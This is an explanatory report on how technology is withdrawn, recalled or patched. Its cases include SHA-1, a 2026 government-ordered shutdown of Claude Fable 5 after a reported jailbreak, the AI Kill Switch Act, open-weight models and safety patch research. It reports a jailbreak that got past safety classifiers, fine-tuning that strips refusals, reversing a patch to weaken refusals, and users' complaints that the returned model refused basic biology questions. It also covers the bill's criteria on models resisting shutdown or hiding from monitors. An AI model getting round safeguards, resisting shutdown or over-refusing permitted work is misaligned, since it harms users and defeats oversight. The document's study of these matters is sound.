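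In February 2016 Mozilla made an exception and let Symantec issue nine new SHA-1 certificates to the payment company Worldpay, because many of Worldpay's card terminals could not accept the newer kind, SecurityWeek reports. Browser makers also let companies keep SHA-1 on their private networks for longer. Chrome's exemption for these networks was due to end in 2019, according to Feisty Duck's *TLS 1.3 in final stages and SHA-1 deprecation*.

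Google scheduled the general cut-off of SHA-1 certificates for Chrome 56, at the end of January 2017 (InfoQ, *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates*, 2016). Firefox refused the certificates for a growing share of its users and planned to do so for everyone on 24 February. The day before, researchers from Google and CWI Amsterdam, a Dutch institute, published the first practical collision (Mozilla, *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web*, 2017). They had needed about 2<sup>63</sup> calculations. If the browser makers had waited for this proof that SHA-1 could be broken, they would have started a migration of several years with a working attack already public.

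SHA-1 is still used in places where browsers cannot block it. Federal agencies may use it to check old signatures and in some methods that do not depend on collisions being hard to find. The programmers' tool Git still identifies most stored files by their SHA-1 fingerprints. On 31 December 2030, NIST will end SHA-1's remaining approved uses for protecting new information, although people may still need it to handle information protected earlier. Federal agencies will then be unable to buy encryption modules that use SHA-1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*.

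Three browser makers could end SHA-1 on the public web, but only the owners of card terminals and private networks could remove it from those systems. An AI developer has much more direct control over a model that it hosts. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in a few hours.

### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. Fable 5 had strong safety classifiers and went on general sale.

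Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within days, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had requested feedback.

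Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not explain (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatening civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to both models.

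### Why a ban on foreign users stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get government permission before giving either model to a foreign national, but it did not order a worldwide shutdown. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The restriction therefore applied to a German student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own staff, as well as to a German in Berlin. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that a control on the model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

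Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, people can open an account with an email address and easily disguise their location. Forrester's *Total Recall* adds that cloud hosts and deployers would have had to check their users too. If the furniture retailer's chat service had used Fable 5, it might have had to ask shoppers for their nationality before answering their questions. Anthropic had only hours to comply, so it disabled both models for everybody.

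Forrester argues that Anthropic could have kept US users online if it had already been able to verify citizenship. That would have required collecting personal information from a very large number of people in advance, in case such an order came. An order aimed at certain uses of the model, such as finding security flaws, would not have needed nationality checks.

### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that the government did not treat other companies' models the same way because none was as capable as Mythos.

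Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked.

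Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the Amazon jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed the company's response to the jailbreak for the export control order.

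### Anthropic's account and its critics

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the jailbreak as narrow, the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and the evidence the government had provided as only verbal. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic denied refusing to resolve the problem and said it had received explicit approval to release Fable 5.

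The main technical claims come from Anthropic. It reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, that Fable 5's safeguards were more effective than those of any earlier model, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had shown her the report, but her opinion is still useful because few critics had read it.

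Anthropic also objected to the government's standard, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release a new one. This is a strong objection, because almost every model has narrow jailbreaks. But the government had reason to be more cautious about Fable 5 than about other models. Anthropic itself had described the underlying model as too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so a report that someone had got past them deserved a quick investigation. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus made this point more harshly, arguing that Anthropic had brought the order on itself (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

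Other critics doubted that the shutdown made anyone safer. Luta Security argued that it harmed defenders without slowing attackers. If other models could do the same work, as Anthropic's tests indicated, attackers only had to switch to one of them. Defenders could switch too, but the organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost the most capable tool they had.

### Effects on customers and cloud hosts

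The shutdown extended to companies that resold the models. Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* quotes Amazon's cloud business as saying that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on the same day. Both kept offering Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so customers could switch to those.

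Forrester thinks most businesses suffered little, because Fable 5 was only days old and few had built it into their products. But some people had started relying on it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. A suspension after six months of use would have caused far more trouble.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for the suspended models even in places where they had not deliberately chosen them (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). A program may request a model by an alias, a general name that points to the newest version, so a company could have started using Fable 5 without deciding to. Another program may switch to it automatically when its usual model is busy, and a supplier's sales software may use it without the customer knowing. The firm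 also advised customers to record when they cut off access and which substitute they used, and to check their contracts and data rules before moving work to another model.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic worked with the government on the new safety classifier, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but causes more false alarms. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate two weeks earlier.

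Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a limited group of US organisations use Mythos 5, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited a little longer.

Fable 5 behaved differently after it returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained it refused basic biology questions and restricted their coding work more than before. Anthropic promised to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests. A deployer that had tested Fable 5 in early June needed to test it again, because more of the deployer's requests might now go to Opus 4.8.

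### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department uses these letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Because the letter was private, other developers could not read the reasons for it and check whether their own models might be next.

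Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two weaknesses in Lutnick's restriction. He cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the model's parameters, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

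The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them. It could also argue that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been less necessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

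The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the dispute over access ended long before the legal question was likely to be settled. A future administration could try the same kind of order.

### Planned retirement

Developers and deployers usually give some notice before retiring old models, but it can be short. On 18 June 2026, GitHub gave 11 days' notice that it would remove a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 from Copilot on 29 June (GitHub, *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)*, 2026). In September it gave 29 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.7 and named Claude Opus 5 as the replacement. Anthropic had given its direct customers six months to leave Claude 2. A company that uses a model through a deployer may have much less time to switch than a direct customer.

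Copilot customers can also have trouble when a model is retired, even if a replacement exists. The administrator of a business account may have to enable the new model before programmers can use it. If the administrator misses the notice, programmers can lose the old model without gaining the new one.

Companies sometimes make exceptions when retiring a model. When GitHub removed Claude Sonnet 4.6 for others, it kept the model for individual subscribers on annual plans, so that people who had already paid for the year would still have a model of that type. GitHub also postponed the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 from 1 May to 6 May, and announced the delay only on 1 May (GitHub).

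Users may depend on a model for reasons that its replacement's test scores do not measure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many people complained. Some of them missed its warmth and writing style. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was still a large number of people.

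Advance notice gives customers time to test a substitute, but attackers can also use the old version during that time. A developer that finds a dangerous fault should therefore put a temporary block in place at once instead of waiting for the retirement date.

### How robotaxi recalls work

Under US vehicle law, a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect, including one in software, must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA publishes a description of the defect, the number of vehicles affected and the remedy.

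Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. It had already installed corrected software on its fleet by the end of 2024, so the recall protected no additional passengers, but it put the fault on the public record. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, acted faster after one of its vehicles collided with a car in Las Vegas in April 2025. It paused driverless service, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles.

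A recall does not prove that the repair worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because some had failed to wait for stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. It had updated the software in November, but the city's school district kept reporting violations. The district could check the promised fix against its bus camera footage, but customers have no such check when an AI developer changes a classifier without telling them.

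Regulators can also restrict one use of a vehicle while allowing others. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide but kept running on city streets. By the end of that month it had issued two more recalls, one of them before a fix was ready (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Carscoops, November 2026).

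This approach would have suited Fable 5. The alleged danger concerned cybersecurity, so officials could have demanded a block on cybersecurity requests and left the model available to people writing reports or translating letters. But such a block is harder to enforce than a ban on freeways. A car's location is easy to measure, whereas a classifier has to judge what a request is for, and the jailbreak was a way around that judgement. A temporary block would therefore have had to cover nearly everything related to software security.

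### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. A withdrawal stops the system from reaching new customers through the supply chain. A recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and means disabling it, taking it out of service or returning it to its provider. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, within a deadline they set of at most 15 working days.

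Many of the rules those authorities will enforce have not yet taken effect. The obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

General-purpose models like Fable 5 come under separate rules, which the European Commission enforces. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk that affects the EU as a whole, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.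 Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the rules.

The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case, officials can skip this step but must then hear the company as soon as possible. If these powers had existed in June 2026, the Commission would probably have begun with questions and tests, because the public evidence against Fable 5 did not include an actual attack. That slower process would have kept the model available, but it would also have prolonged the danger if the government's fears were right.

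### A proposed American shutdown law

Congress has considered a dedicated power since the Fable 5 dispute. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as in committee.

The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off particular accounts or shut the model down entirely. It would also tell the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving essential operations to an earlier version. After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to take measures in proportion to the danger, and the company would have to tell users where practicable.

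The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the company would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that ignored an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

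The bill would probably not have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak. Covered incidents include a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, escaping control, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Amazon's researchers had reported a test result, and the bill excludes structured testing. It would also not have covered the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI rolled back on its own. The high bar for emergency orders protects companies from a weak case, but it also means the department could not use the power to prevent a first disaster from a known jailbreak.

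### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Targeting | Fallback version | Due process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers' removal of SHA-1 | Years | Public websites, with exceptions | SHA-2, available from the start | Dates announced years ahead; no formal appeal |
| US export directive, June 2026 | Hours | In practice, every user of two models | Older Claude models, but the order required none | Private letter, with no hearing first |
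| Planned model retirement | Days to months | One version, sometimes with exemptions | Usually a named newer model | Notice, but rarely any appeal |
| US vehicle recall | Days to months | A specified defect and group of vehicles | None required | Public record; a hearing before regulators force a recall |
| EU AI Act | Usually weeks | Can cover one system or model | None required | A chance to respond, before or soon after the decision |
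| Proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Immediate after an order | Can cover one account or the whole model | An earlier version is among the options | Reconsideration and court review, both after the order |

The export directive was the fastest of the government routes, but it did worst on the other tests. The fallback was partly luck, because Anthropic had older models that could take over most work and customers had not depended on Fable 5 for long.

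An emergency order can be fast and still allow due process if it is temporary. An official could order a company to block a dangerous use within hours, give it the evidence in writing the same day, and let the order lapse after a week unless an independent reviewer agreed to extend it. In Anthropic's case, this would have forced an early answer to the disputed question of whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything that other models did not.

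An order could also be limited to particular accounts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for up to 30 days to detect misuse, so it could search them for the reported technique and suspend the accounts that had used it. This would not stop a new attacker, but investigators would learn whether anyone outside Amazon had found the jailbreak, which would help them decide whether to cut off everyone else.

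## Copies that no one can reach

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because only Anthropic and its cloud partners ran the model. With other systems, someone may know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to change it. A router may have its encryption built into a chip, and the developer of an open-weight model has no access to the copies that other people have downloaded.

### Equipment that cannot take new encryption

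During the Y2K repair, agencies had to replace any program whose source code they had lost. Some equipment handled dates in a read-only chip and also needed replacing, but some owners set its clock back 28 years instead. The calendar repeats over that period, so 1972 and 2000 were both leap years that began on a Saturday. A door-lock controller set to 1972 would still lock the offices at weekends, although anyone who read its log had to add 28 years. This gave the owner time to buy a new controller. No similar trick works for encryption, because changing a device's settings doesn't affect whether a quantum computer can break RSA.

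The hardest devices to fix are those that check their own software. When a router starts up, a chip checks that the manufacturer signed the router's basic software, called firmware, before running it. The chip uses a public key that the factory stored in it permanently, and engineers call this starting point a hardware root of trust. Manufacturers make the key unchangeable because malicious software could otherwise replace it with an attacker's key. But if it is an RSA or elliptic-curve key, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge firmware that the chip accepts, and the owner can't replace the key with a post-quantum one.

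Other devices have too little memory. An ML-KEM public key is 37 times the size of an X25519 one, and a small sensor or smart card may not have room for it. Equipment in power grids and factories can stay in service for decades and may outlast its manufacturer. If the manufacturer's private signing key is lost when it closes, nobody can issue an update that the device will accept, even if its hardware could run the new method.

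On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust, because these may be impossible to update after purchase. It also told them to plan to replace hardware already in the field and to make sure systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the last of the advisory's six steps is to triage the systems that operators cannot upgrade and add live detection for the weak cryptography that remains. In practice, that means deciding what to do with each of these systems and watching the network for connections that still use the old methods.

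The advice also applies to equipment that agencies have not bought yet. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some of what agencies buy today may be impossible to secure later. This is the strongest argument for the NSA's purchasing rule.

Replacement is expensive. Keenan Skelly, who runs the firm Divergent Labs, gave laptops, firewalls and office badge readers as examples of devices whose cryptography is set at the factory. "You can't patch your way to post-quantum on that gear," she said, and most organisations have not budgeted for new equipment. They may not have much choice of products either. Mark Dalton's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (R Street Institute, 2026) counts only 16 post-quantum implementations with current FIPS 140 certification in September.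 Dalton also warns operators not to read "immediate" as an instruction to finish immediately, since installing the new algorithms on equipment that cannot handle them would cause outages.

### Four choices for a hospital

Suppose the hospital from the example of Mosca's inequality owns 200 heart monitors that can use only RSA. Replacing them all would be the only complete repair, and at £3,000 each it would cost £600,000.

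It could put them on a network with no internet connection. Nurses could still read them from the ward desk, but a consultant could not check a patient from home.

A hospital could put a gateway in front of its monitors. A small computer at the edge of the ward would add a layer of post-quantum encryption to the monitors' traffic before sending it over the internet, and another at the far end would remove it. A spy who recorded the traffic between the two could not read it later with a quantum computer. The gateway could also block firmware without a valid post-quantum signature, if the manufacturer supplied signatures. But an attacker who got into the ward's own network would face only the old protection.

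Finally, the hospital could accept the risk. That might be sensible for a monitor that stores no patient records and that the hospital plans to scrap in 2029, if somebody writes down who made the decision and when the monitor must be removed from use.

Most owners will probably combine these options. They can do this because they know where their equipment is, so hospital staff, for example, can walk to every monitor.

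### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A program that runs an open-weight model doesn't need to contact the developer. The developer can delete the model's file from its own page to stop new downloads there, but it can't remove copies from a student's laptop, a company's server or another website that has posted the file (a mirror).

People also fine-tune these models, training them further for a task such as writing code, and publish the new versions. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) counted about 2,700 versions derived from four small models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The count leaves out private versions and any whose makers didn't tag them with the original model's name.

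Merging makes the copies even harder to trace. Someone can average the parameters of two related models to make a new file that contains part of each. Platforms can find exact copies by comparing fingerprints, the same kind of hash that website certificates use, but even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint.

A recall order from the European Commission would have the same limits. The developer could obey by ending its own distribution and warning users, but it could not take back the copies.

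### Google takes Gemma off its website

Google publishes the parameters of its Gemma models and used to let people try them in AI Studio, a website for developers. In late October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation against her and supported it with links to news stories that did not exist. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* reports that she called this defamation. Google answered that it had never meant consumers to use Gemma for factual questions, and removed it from AI Studio. Developers could still reach it through Google's programming interface (API), according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

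Blackburn's office told VentureBeat that AI companies should shut models down "until you can control it". Google could have shut its models down on its own computers, but not on anyone else's. A year later, Han and Takahashi included a Gemma 3 model among the four small models they examined for descendants, and used another as a judge in their experiments.

Google does not seem to have tried to withdraw the files, so the episode is only a partial test of a recall. A case from April 2024 is a better test. Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down shortly afterwards because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded it, and some uploaded it again.

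Hosted access to Gemma later proved less durable than the downloaded copies. Users in the Google developer forum thread *Gemma 3 API not working* complain that Google's API suddenly stopped recognising Gemma 3 models, although Gemma 4 still worked. A few forum posts are weak evidence and do not show whether Google had given notice, but anyone who had downloaded the model could have kept using it.

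### Patching other people's versions

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may get one that is less safe than it expects, because training a model for a new task can unintentionally weaken its safety behaviour. In a November 2026 study, Han and Takahashi tested a patch for this.

The researchers began with the 2,700 tagged descendants of small models, those with one to two billion parameters. A keyword filter left about 1,300. An AI model then checked whether each description covered the version's task, training method, data and safety, and the researchers chose a varied set from the best-documented ones. They kept eight versions related to Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and four derived from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, making 14 models with the two originals. The sample favours well-documented versions and includes some that their makers deliberately made less safe, so it doesn't show how unsafe a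 typical download is. The researchers later added two families of larger models.

To build the patch, they gave the original model harmful and harmless prompts and recorded the numbers inside each layer just before the model began to answer. They averaged the numbers for each group of prompts and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction that roughly describes how a layer's numbers shift when a request is harmful. The patch alters the weights so that the layer's output along that direction becomes 20 per cent larger (40 per cent for the bigger models). If fine-tuning has weakened a model's reaction to harmful requests, the patched version should refuse more of them.

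The method involves no training. Finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, and the same patch worked on every version in the family. An operator can load it as an adapter and remove it later.

The researchers took 12,538 prompts from 15 public tests, used about 60 per cent of them to build patches and scored the models on the rest. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Each table cell gives the original model's score, then the average score of the fine-tuned versions, then the average for the same versions with the patch.

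| Family | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses help with cyberattacks | Answers harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 / 50.9 / 59.3 | 61.0 / 56.1 / 59.1 | 27.4 / 30.0 / 27.9 | 16.9 / 7.3 / 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 / 64.7 / 68.2 | 62.3 / 60.1 / 69.0 | 46.4 / 26.3 / 24.4 | 31.2 / 22.0 / 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 / 66.0 / 67.2 | 74.9 / 66.6 / 70.5 | 35.1 / 31.3 / 26.9 | 36.5 / 23.1 / 24.7 |
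| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 / 52.7 / 58.3 | 66.5 / 66.6 / 69.6 | 44.6 / 41.1 / 33.5 | 51.4 / 43.0 / 40.5 |

The small Llama versions had lost 4.9 points on harmful requests, and the patch added about 8.5, which put them above the original. The small Qwen versions had not become less safe on this measure. Their main fault was refusing harmless requests, and the patch made that slightly worse. After the patch, the models in the largest family answered noticeably fewer harmless requests.

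The safety losses look smaller without one of the eight Llama "versions", which is Meta's raw model from before safety training and so had none to lose. Leaving it out cuts the average loss on harmful requests from 4.9 points to 3.1, and the loss on cyberattacks from 4.8 to 0.6. The scores may also be too crude to show which models are dangerous. A version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original on harmful requests, while one trained to write code scored about 3 points below.

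Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent. Using a single judge could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss. The researchers treat the sizes of the changes as rough. Three of the eight Llama versions scored lower overall with the patch than without it, so a company would have to test its own version before and after patching. The prompts were also fixed in advance, and nobody tried to break the patched models.

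Someone could also subtract the patch instead of adding it, which makes the model refuse less. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to review the risk of misuse before they release the patch files, but that review would also slow down the companies that need them.

### A patch prepared in advance

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, July 2026) reports much larger gains in a setting that favours the defender. Some AI companies fine-tune a model on data that a customer uploads, then host the result. A customer could upload harmful examples and get a model that answers dangerous questions. In the study, the company patches the model after fine-tuning, and the customer never receives the model's parameters.

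The company prepares the patch by simulating the attack. It briefly trains a copy of the model on a mix of harmful examples and ordinary tasks, which makes the copy a little less safe. Then it freezes the copy and trains the patch on top of it to restore the refusals without worsening performance on the ordinary tasks. It repeats these two steps many times. The copy becomes steadily less safe, so the patch has to work on both mildly and badly damaged models. One patch serves every customer who starts from the same base model, and applying it takes about half a second.

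The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on between 100 and 1,000 harmful examples. Afterwards, only 2 to 18 per cent of the models' answers to a separate set of harmful questions were safe. With the patch, 100 per cent were safe in all six tests, and between 94 and 100 per cent were safe when customers mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones. The patched models scored within 1.7 points of the unpatched models on summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving school maths problems.

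As the researchers increased the strength of an older method, RESTA, the share of safe answers from a malicious customer's model rose from 10.5 to 74.4 per cent, but the score of an ordinary customer's model fell from 50.4 to 6.3. With TRACE, 99.7 per cent of the malicious customer's model's answers were safe, and the ordinary customer's model scored 50.4.

These results don't cover the side effect that Han and Takahashi found. None of the three ordinary tasks includes many harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model that refused all such questions could have scored just as well. Li and colleagues also did not test the patch against attackers who know about it.

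### Who installs a voluntary patch

Either patch can help only when the person running the model wants it to be safer. The owner of an unrepaired payroll program suffered from the fault, so they had a reason to fix it, and the same is usually true of the owner of an old router. But someone who uses an open-weight model to write scam messages benefits from the missing safeguards and has no reason to install them.

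Suppose 1,000 companies and ten criminals run the same faulty model, and 600 of the companies but none of the criminals install the patch. Accidental harm might fall by more than half, and the developer could report that about 59 per cent of users had upgraded, but all ten criminals would still have the old version. A developer should therefore not treat patch downloads as evidence that deliberate misuse has fallen.

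Careful users can miss a patch too. A warning may refer to Llama, while a company using a merged version of Llama knows it only by the name a stranger gave it. Medicare's experience with doctors' offices suggests that some users will not act even on a direct warning.

### Who can still act

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024) lists what a developer can do about a model already in use: block particular users, limit the number of requests, filter the answers, prohibit certain uses or shut the model down. These tools require people to reach the model through the developer's own service, so they don't work on downloaded copies. But anyone else who hosts an open-weight model for customers can use all of them.

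Cloud companies are therefore the strongest remaining point of control. Cloudflare, for example, could move every Workers AI customer to a patched GLM-5.3 in a day without help from Z.ai. A cloud company has less control when a customer rents processors and loads a model onto them, because the company may not know which model is running. It can still close the customer's account after a report of abuse.

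Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a file, ask people to identify themselves before they download it, or put a warning on its page. Tags link each version to its original, so platforms could also warn the owners of all tagged descendants at once. Deleting a file mainly stops casual users, since a determined user can look for a mirror.

The default download may matter more. Many programs request a model by name and get whatever file the developer currently offers under that name. If the developer puts the patched file there, new installations get the fix without anyone choosing it, much as browser users got post-quantum key establishment, but existing copies stay as they are. Companies that have tested the old file need a way to keep it for a while, with a clear warning.

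Defences outside the model, the equivalent of the hospital's gateway, work whichever version an attacker uses. A bank that phones customers on a known number before it sends a large payment can stop a scam no matter who or what wrote the message. A software company that repairs a flaw protects its customers from every model that could have found it. Laboratories that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences. But potential victims have to pay for most of these defences, and some harms, such as a fake intimate picture of a real person, have no obvious defence of this kind.

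### What open weights are worth

The same freedom that makes a recall impossible also protects users. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, companies that ran their own open-weight models kept working. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to anyone. Han and Takahashi could not have tested their patch on other people's versions if the parameters had been secret. And if the developer of an open-weight model goes out of business, its users can still repair it themselves, which the owner of an orphaned router cannot do.

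Whether these benefits justify the loss of control depends largely on what else an attacker could use. As critics of the Fable 5 shutdown argued, withdrawing one model achieves little if attackers can switch to another, and keeping it private from the start would not have achieved much more. Caution is most justified when a model can do something dangerous that no other available model can. A developer has to weigh the benefits against the loss of control before publishing the file, just as an agency has to consider a router's root of trust before buying the router.

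One compromise is to offer such a model as a hosted service for some months and publish the parameters later. The developer could find and fix faults while it still controlled every copy, and other models might catch up in the meantime. During those months, however, users could suddenly lose access, as Fable 5's customers did. Attackers may also find new jailbreaks after the parameters are public.

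The furniture retailer could reduce its exposure by choosing an open-weight model as its standby substitute. Its inventory would then need to list the original model's name, who fine-tuned it, the file's fingerprint and any patches. An employee would also have to watch for safety notices and install the fixes, because no supplier could do this for the retailer.

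## Paying for prevention and judging it afterwards

Safety fixes cost money and interrupt services, and when one works, the harm never happens. Critics can then argue that there was no danger, and nobody can rerun events to find out. This happened with Y2K. Many people who worked on the repair see it as a model for handling other technical dangers, while its critics see it as an expensive overreaction.

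### What the Y2K repair cost

Government and business in the United States together spent about $100 billion on Year 2000 repairs, according to a Commerce Department estimate. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion of that. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, also gives estimates from two consultancies, one of $134 billion and the other of $150 billion to $225 billion. Estimates for the whole world run from $200 billion to $500 billion. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, preferred the lowest. He explained in an interview, published by the Office of International Information Programs as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that he had assumed the US accounted for about half of the total.

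The federal figure is firmer, but it kept growing. GAO told Congress that the estimate rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999. The health department's share rose from $91 million to $1.1 billion. Koskinen took this growth as a sign that the problem was harder than experts had expected. By May 1999 OMB had also identified about $144 million that two departments had taken from the emergency Y2K fund for unrelated costs. Nine of the 24 largest agencies had not tracked their actual Y2K spending separately between 1996 and 1998, and the Interior Department said nobody had required it to.

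The total also includes computers that organisations would have replaced within two or three years anyway, so the true cost of that part was only the cost of buying early. But the total leaves out the cost of delaying other projects, many of which GAO found agencies had postponed, including work on computer security.

### What failed anyway

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Deloitte's international Y2K work, lists more than 30 failures that followed the date change. Most were small. A New York video shop billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years, and about 900 families in South Korea lost their heating.

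The most serious British failure involved PathLAN, a program that nine hospitals used to help identify pregnancies with a high risk of Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it miscalculated the women's dates of birth, and more than 150 women received wrong results. Some who were at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The fault went undetected until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome.

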